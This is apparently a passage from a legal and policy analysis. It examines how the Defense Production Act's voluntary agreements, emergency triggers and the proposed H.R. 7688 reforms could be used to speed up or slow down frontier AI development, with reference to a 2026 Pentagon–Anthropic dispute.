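### How a voluntary agreement works

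Section 708 contains a procedure for letting competitors cooperate. For an AI slowdown, it would work like this:

1. The president finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
2. A Senate-confirmed official acts as the sponsor. At least ten days before talking to the developers, the sponsor consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the Attorney General must approve the talks.
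3. The sponsor announces a meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead, and then chairs it. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC take part.
4. The developers draft an agreement. Antitrust officials receive a word-for-word transcript of each meeting.
5. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress.
6. The Attorney General finds in writing that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of one could reasonably achieve the purpose, and publishes that finding.

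The agreement lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it. The developers can also adopt a "plan of action" for carrying out the agreement. For a slowdown, the plan might specify which test results trigger a pause, who checks that everyone has stopped, and when work can resume.

Interested people can attend the meetings and comment in writing. But the sponsor can close a meeting that would reveal classified information or trade secrets, and discussions of what unreleased models can do would involve a lot of both. The public can also read the transcripts, with similar exceptions. If officials withhold too much, a federal court in Washington can order them to release more.

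Once the agreement takes effect, a federal employee must attend the meetings held to carry it out. The companies must keep records and open them to the sponsor and antitrust officials. Either the sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC. The antitrust protection does not cover anything the companies do after the agreement is changed or ended.

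That protection is a defense a company must prove in court against federal or state antitrust claims, civil or criminal. The company must show that it followed the rules and the agreement's terms, and that the government authorized and actively supervised the agreement. Once the agreement is in force, the company's conduct must also fall within its scope. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

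Felstead describes a difficulty in ordinary antitrust cases, where detailed terms and strict monitoring are evidence against the companies. Under section 708, they would help the companies show that they had stayed within an approved plan.

Section 708 also gives companies a defense against breach of contract claims if the breach was mainly caused by an action taken "during an emergency" to carry out a voluntary agreement. A developer that paused might need this defense if it had promised customers a new model or agreed to rent chips for the canceled run. It would still have to limit the other party's losses.

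### Voluntary agreements from oil to munitions

Congress originally gave companies much more protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that the 1950 law gave companies immunity for anything they did at the president's request under a voluntary agreement. Officials approved the first agreements within a year, according to the law firm White & Case (2020).

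In an important early example, American oil companies used a voluntary agreement in 1951, after Iran nationalized its oil industry, to share information and redirect supplies to allied countries. They used a version of the agreement again during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Egypt blocked the canal. The companies were ready to act, but Eisenhower's administration held back the plan for Europe until Britain and France had agreed to withdraw their troops. The government could therefore use its control over an agreement as diplomatic leverage.

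In 1975 Congress replaced the antitrust immunity with a defense and added most of the current procedure. It also moved international agreements for oil emergencies to a separate energy law. The U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements* makes that law the only route to antitrust protection for those agreements. The requirement that officials actively supervise an agreement dates from 1991.

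On March 27, 2020, during the pandemic, Trump authorized Homeland Security and Health and Human Services to sponsor agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement on medical supplies took effect 143 days later, on August 17. More recently, the Justice Department approved an Energy Department agreement that lets companies coordinate the supply of nuclear fuel, from mining to reprocessing.

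In the newest use of the Act, Trump signed a memo on June 11, 2026, invoking section 708 so that munitions suppliers could work on shortages together. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the industrial base, said the suppliers could now "essentially collude". He had been pushing for this for nine months, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026). He wanted to gather the ten to twelve companies interested in making solid rocket motors and ask them how the government should buy the motors.

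### Would section 708 cover a slowdown?

These agreements were all meant to increase supply or send it where it was needed. A slowdown would do the opposite. Before 2009, section 708 probably could not have covered one, because agreements had to support defense through preparedness programs and the expansion of "productive capacity and supply". Congress removed those words in 2009, and an agreement now only has to "help provide for the national defense".

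The older purpose still appears in the section's title in the U.S. Code and in the Federal Emergency Management Agency's standing procedures, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981). A sponsor might therefore want to write new procedures before approving a slowdown. The Attorney General would have to approve them, and they could take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

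The current text of section 708 seems broad enough to allow a slowdown if the president finds a direct threat to national defense. A model that could help someone attack the power grid might justify that finding. The Attorney General could then rely on Anthropic's argument that one company pausing alone would accomplish little. This is an inference, since no administration has used section 708 to reduce output.

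If the required procedures already existed, the formal waiting periods would add up to less than two weeks, because the notice period for the first meeting could overlap with the ten-day consultation. Experience suggests the process would still take months. Felstead cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, that length would more than double in the time the pandemic agreement took.

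Section 708 has a shortcut for an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". If the president personally decides that an agreement is necessary, the sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation. The Attorney General still has to approve the talks and make the final finding. The shortcut would help after an AI system had damaged the grid, but not if developers wanted to pause before any such damage.

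Participation is also voluntary. A developer that refused to join could keep training, and so could one in China. Section 708 does not protect companies from foreign competition law, so Google might face a claim in Europe over the pause. Section 708 would not help much with the September lawsuit either, because the companies' earlier statements were not part of an agreement initiated by the president.

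The greatest obstacle at present is the president. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a slowdown. The administration answered, as the headline indicates, that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse.

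This suspicion is reasonable, because the companies asking to slow down are already ahead, and a pause that also bound newer rivals could protect their position. Section 708 addresses part of the concern and is much narrower than a broad exemption, since the FTC would take part, the participants would have to be reasonably representative of their part of the industry, and the government could end the agreement at any time. But the sponsor could define "their part of the industry" as the handful of leading developers, leaving smaller ones to rely on the public comments.

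### The voluntary route of 2026

The Trump administration has so far used none of these powers on AI safety. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to qualify.

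Trump had canceled an earlier version with stricter requirements, saying it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the final order for letting the same agency set the standard and judge the models without an outside check.

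On September 29, Trump signed a second order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The same day, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to review the findings.

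The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Nextgov/FCW). Trump called the administration's accord with the industry "morally binding". The administration announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

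Executive Order 14409 does not mention the Defense Production Act and relies only on the president's general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". The September order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), opens with the same general formula, and renaming a technology does not require the Act. Press accounts of the accord do not connect it with the Act.

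The accord also does not appear to be a voluntary agreement under section 708, despite the similar name. Such an agreement requires a presidential finding, public notice and a finding by the Attorney General, and the administration has not announced any of these. The companies therefore probably have no special antitrust defense for anything they do under the accord. That matters little for audits, which do not limit output, but would matter if the companies tried to use the accord to agree on a pause.

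Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord but thinks that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. No one has announced a way to enforce the accord, so it is unclear what would happen if a company broke its promise during a crisis. The government could then use the Act, but it would have to replace a weak commitment with a compulsory order in the middle of an emergency.

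### Speed against deliberation

The case for keeping these powers ready is that Congress may not act in time. Duball reports that after the September meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". An attack by an AI system could do most of its damage in hours. If officials had to wait for a new law before asking developers what had happened, they might lose the chance to prevent a second attack.

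The opposite view is that a standing law lets officials treat urgency as a reason to skip the debate. Congress has voted for the Act dozens of times, but it has never voted on whether the government may order delivery of an AI model before its developer has finished testing it. The 2020 meatpacking order is a good reason for concern, because it rested on a shortage that industry leaders may have exaggerated. A claim that the country needs an AI model immediately would be even harder for outsiders to check, because much of the evidence would be classified.

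Both views are partly right, but the Act does not speed up every response equally. An agency can order faster delivery with little more than a judgment about national defense. Developers that want to slow down together need a presidential finding, a sponsor, public notice and the Attorney General's approval. There are good reasons for each requirement, since agreements among competitors often harm consumers. Together, though, they make the Act much easier to use for speeding up AI than for slowing it down. Congress probably never intended this, because it wrote the law in 1950 to increase weapons production, when presidents seldom needed suppliers to slow down.

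The case for speed is also stronger for some uses than for others. The government can cancel an unnecessary reporting requirement the next day, after wasting some engineers' time. It may be unable to undo an unnecessary early deployment if the model has already caused an accident or someone has stolen a copy. On that basis, mandatory reports are the best use of standby power in an AI crisis, and early deployment is the most dangerous.

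Congress can also act quickly in an emergency. In 2020 Trump signed the CARES Act two weeks after declaring a national emergency, while the voluntary agreement on medical supplies took almost five months. After a serious AI incident, a short law requiring developers to pause might pass before a section 708 agreement could take effect. Such a law would also largely remove the antitrust problem, as Felstead points out, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. However, the pandemic was already killing Americans when Congress acted, and Congress would probably be much slower to agree on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

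## Would stricter triggers or sunsets restrain the Act?

A stricter trigger would probably do little to restrain the Act, because the president usually decides whether the trigger has been met. A sunset is a stronger limit in principle, since the power ends unless Congress acts, but Congress now renews the Act in bills it can hardly refuse to pass. The main reform proposal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would add a trigger and a longer sunset, but it probably would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Title I against Anthropic.

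### Three designs for emergency law

The Act has an end date. Until then, officials can use Title I whenever they judge that national defense requires it.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 works differently, requiring the president to declare an emergency before using certain powers. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, one of them from the bank panic of 1933. They kept about 470 provisions of law available to the president. The 1976 law ended the powers that depended on those four. For a new emergency, the president must publish the declaration, tell Congress and name the statutes he plans to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he gives notice that it will continue.

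The law does not define "emergency". A declaration gives the president access to more than 120 powers in other statutes. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most sanctions. That law also requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad.

About 50 national emergencies are now in force. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest on November 14, 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

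Congress originally planned to end emergencies by a vote that did not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled out that kind of vote in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress could not override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but Joe Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

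Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a third design in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a major terrorist attack, the president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. A majority in Congress could then extend them for two or three months. The next two-month extension would require 60 percent of the vote, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. Ackerman expected almost everyone to support the president right after an attack, but as the danger faded, a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60 percent for every extension after the first.

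| | The Act | National Emergencies Act | Ackerman's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the power available | A judgment about national defense | A presidential declaration | An attack, then votes in Congress |
| What keeps it available | A new law before each end date | A yearly notice from the president | Votes of 50, 60, 70 and then 80 percent |
| If Congress does nothing | The power ends | The power continues | The power ends |
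| Senators needed to end it | 41, by filibuster | 67, to override a veto | 21 at the last stage |

The most important difference is that the Act lapses unless Congress extends it, so its opponents only have to block an extension. A declared emergency can continue without a vote in Congress, and ending one against the president's wishes takes two-thirds of both houses.

Blocking an extension is harder than the table suggests, because opponents may have to block the government's funding too. Ackerman's supermajority rule would not solve this problem unless Congress had to vote on the Act separately. The September 2026 stopgap funding bill, which extended the Act to December 11, passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Those are 94 percent and 89 percent of the votes cast, enough for even the last stage of Ackerman's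 scale, but hardly any members were basing their vote on the Act.

With a separate vote, the rule might be too strict, because twenty-one senators could stop the Pentagon from placing the rated orders it uses in routine buying. Ackerman's design suits rare and drastic powers better, such as an order to halt a training run. It also has a legal weakness, because he proposed it as an ordinary statute, which a later Congress could repeal by a simple majority.

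### Do emergency powers only grow?

Supporters of strict limits often argue that governments keep the powers they gain in a crisis. Robert Higgs, an economic historian, made the best-known version of this argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He accepts that officials give up some powers when a crisis ends, but argues that they keep enough to leave the government larger after each crisis than it would otherwise have become. New agencies and the businesses that benefit from them defend the emergency programs, court rulings become precedents, and the public gets used to a larger government. Governments also put emergency laws to new uses. In 1933, for example, Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks under a 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies.

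Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors who favor giving presidents wide latitude in emergencies, reject ratchet arguments in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They point out that governments have often abandoned wartime measures and ask why the process should run in only one direction. A power may also survive because the crisis showed it was useful. But their book is mainly about civil liberties and Higgs's is mainly about the economy, so each could be right about its own subject.

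The history of the Defense Production Act gives each side some support. Congress let four of the seven titles lapse in 1953, and the AI reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months, so the government's powers under the Act have sometimes shrunk. But the definition of "national defense" has mostly grown, and the reform bill would expand it again by adding "public health emergency preparedness and response activities".

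Higgs would presumably call this another turn of the ratchet, while Posner and Vermeule could say that Congress had learned something from the pandemic. The growth of a power cannot settle which is right, because both theories predict it. Powers that had stopped being useful are more revealing. Congress left the Act's synthetic fuel sections in place until 2009, more than twenty years after the Reagan administration had given up on the program. That looks more like neglect than learning, which supports Higgs.

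In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule argue that statutes such as the National Emergencies Act barely constrain presidents, and that the main constraints are elections and public opinion. The 50 standing emergencies are good evidence for the claim about statutes. But other legal limits have worked. A court ruling forced Harry Truman to give up the steel mills he had seized. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs because the law he relied on did not authorize tariffs, so it did not have to decide whether there was a real emergency.

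Courts seem much more willing to decide what a power includes than whether the country faces an emergency. Congress would therefore probably restrain a president more by defining what he may order than when he may order it.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, with two other Republicans and two Democrats on February 25, 2026, the day after Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The bill is long and technical, so its sponsors had almost certainly drafted most of it before the ultimatum. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15. The Congressional Research Service reported that no senator had introduced a companion bill as of August 13.

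The main changes, apart from the trigger, are these:

| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| End date | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |
| Cap on the Fund's year-end balance | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Large section 303 projects | Act of Congress above $50 million, with waivers | Notice to Congress above $100 million |
| Government shareholdings | No stated limit | Less than 15 percent of a company |
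| Maximum fine for disobeying an order or survey | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Where a company can sue | No special court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

The proposed change to section 303 shows how an emergency trigger can weaken over time. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents have used the section's waiver, which any declared emergency unlocks, with some regularity. Trump used it for each of his energy determinations in April 2026. The bill would remove the waiver, but it would also remove the requirement for an act of Congress, so officials would only have to notify two committees.

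The limit on shareholdings responds to a 2025 deal in which the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company. The department relied on section 303, which does not mention buying shares. The bill would let the department buy shares only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and the department would have to sell them as soon as commercially feasible. The bill would also deny Title III aid to companies in which the president, the vice president or their close relatives hold a large stake.

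A 2031 end date would mean fewer deadlines, but little may be lost, since the recent short extensions changed none of the Act's powers. The bill would make agencies report each year on how they used the Act, and the director of the White House budget office would have to testify about it. Regular hearings would probably produce more scrutiny than another one-sentence extension in a funding bill.

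### Would the trigger have stopped Hegseth?

The bill would let the president use certain Title I powers only to "address" one of three things:

- a national emergency he has declared
- a natural disaster he has declared under the Stafford Act
- a public health emergency determined by the Secretary of Health and Human Services

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the emergency trigger in section 101(b), which restricts only control of the general civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service reads the trigger as a limit on Title I in general. Under the bill's wording, the president would need a declared emergency to ration AI chips across the economy, but the Pentagon would not need one to place a rated order for Claude, or probably to attach conditions to a single company's service.

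Even if a court adopted the broader reading, Hegseth would have had several emergency declarations to choose from in February 2026, including George W. Bush's on terrorism in 2001, Carter's on Iran and Barack Obama's on cyberattacks in 2015. The word "address" would require some connection between the emergency and the order, but the military could plausibly say it wanted Claude for all three. Trump could also have declared a new emergency the same day.

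The trigger would still have had some effect. A new declaration would have required Trump's signature and given Congress something to vote on, so Hegseth could not have carried out the threat alone.

The broader reading would also create a problem for ordinary defense buying. If every rated order required a declared emergency, the Pentagon would need one permanently, even in peacetime. Presidents would have another reason to renew old emergencies and would be unlikely to let them all expire. Congress could avoid this by exempting routine military orders and applying the trigger to everything else.

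A trigger would be stronger if Congress had to confirm it. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that Senator Mike Lee of Utah first introduced in 2019, most new emergencies would end after 30 days unless both houses approved them. The president would then need votes in Congress to continue an emergency, and opponents would no longer need a two-thirds majority to end one over a veto.

A smaller edit in H.R. 7688 might have helped Anthropic more than the trigger. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the section would cover only contracts that the president considers "necessary" for national defense. This change clearly applies to rated orders. Since the Pentagon had said it planned neither of the disputed uses, Anthropic could have asked why it was necessary to lift the limits on them. The Pentagon would have answered that commanders needed certainty. The government would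 have had to argue that lifting the limits was necessary, not just appropriate, though a judge might well have deferred to it.

### Side effects on AI

The bill would narrow the survey power more clearly than the power to place orders. It would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705, so the government could collect only information "necessary" to carrying out the Act. It would also limit collection for industry studies to "essential" information. Without the reference to discretion, the government would lose its best argument for judicial deference now that *Chevron* deference has ended. AI developers could then challenge a new survey more easily, even though mandatory reports are probably the safest use of the Act in an AI crisis.

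The bill would also let companies challenge "an action taken under this Act" only in the D.C. Circuit, the court that ruled against Anthropic in September. An appeals court does not normally hear witnesses, so a company might find it harder to prove that an order was retaliation. A company might still be able to sue over a threat in a district court, because a threat is arguably not an action under the Act.

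The most significant addition for AI would let officials "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of "critical technologies" under Title I. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define "relevant". The bill takes its definition of critical technologies from the section on foreign investment, which relies largely on export control lists. Those lists include advanced AI chips, and an AI model could qualify if the Commerce Department placed export controls on it.

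If a future regulation required agencies to test an AI model before using it in the power grid, officials might be able to waive the test for a rated order. The Act gives them no general power to do so today. They would have to list the waiver in an annual report, but Congress might not learn of it until months after the model was in use. The waiver power covers regulations and does not mention statutes, so officials would be less likely to be able to waive a test that Congress had written into law.

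The bill would remove the ten-day minimum for consulting antitrust officials before talks on a voluntary agreement, which would slightly help developers that wanted to slow down together. It would keep the requirements for a presidential finding and the Attorney General's approval.

### Where the bill stands

In June 2026 Davidson offered the whole bill as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed the defense bill 216–212 in July, with an amendment reauthorizing the Act through 2031, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*. H.R. 7688 has the same end date, so the House probably adopted Davidson's reforms, although the article mentions only the extension.

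The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own defense bill in June, but Democrats blocked it from reaching the floor over the war with Iran and the growth in military spending. House Republican leaders planned to merge their version with a disputed measure on voter eligibility. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet voted.

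APPA, a trade group for public power utilities, notes that the Act expires on December 11, a week before Congress is scheduled to adjourn. If the reforms do not become law before this Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Another short extension would keep the Act in force without the trigger or the new waiver.

### A separate law for AI

Congress could instead specify by law what AI developers must report and how the military may use their models. This would apply the lesson of the tariff case by defining the government's powers rather than the conditions for using them.

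A statute could settle most of the reporting questions that Biden's order left open by specifying who must report, how often, on which subjects and how the government must protect the answers. The bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would move in this direction. California passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a hundred times the maximum fine under section 705. A president also could not revoke a statute on his first day in office, though he could enforce it weakly.

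A statute on military use of AI could have removed much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 for a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying many of the personal records that worried Dario Amodei, but it did not become law. If it had, a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would have allowed less of what Anthropic feared. Congress could also enact a clearer rule on autonomous weapons than the Pentagon's current directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and can be rewritten by a defense secretary.

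Such a law would partly satisfy both sides. Congress, rather than a supplier, would set the limits, and they would reflect what AI can now do. The same limits would apply to every AI company, so the Pentagon would not have to negotiate them separately with each one. Anthropic might still want stricter limits than Congress adopted, and the dispute could then return.

The new law would also have to mention the Defense Production Act, or officials could use the Act's Title I to get around the new law. For example, it could bar rated orders from requiring a developer to retrain a model or skip a legally required test. Congress did something similar in 1975 for international agreements on oil emergencies.

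There are good arguments against relying on a separate statute. AI changes faster than Congress legislates, so a fixed computing threshold would become outdated. Congress could let an agency update the threshold, but that would restore some of the discretion the law was meant to remove. A specific law also cannot cover a crisis that nobody foresaw. The Act was useful in 2020 partly because Congress had not tried to list every product the country might need.

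Congress could therefore keep the Act as a backup and put Ackerman's kind of limit on its most drastic uses. For example, it could let the president alone delay a dangerous model for 30 days, then require a larger majority for each extension. Orders to deploy a model before its developer has finished testing it would need a different rule, because a 30-day limit does not help if the harm happens on the first day. Congress could require an independent safety review before any such order, or ban such orders entirely.

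Any of these rules would require Congress to decide how much control the government should have over AI, which is much harder than agreeing on a fund cap. H.R. 7688 may have passed its committee unanimously partly because it doesn't require that decision. It mentions AI only once, in a list of technologies for a new subcommittee to consider studying.
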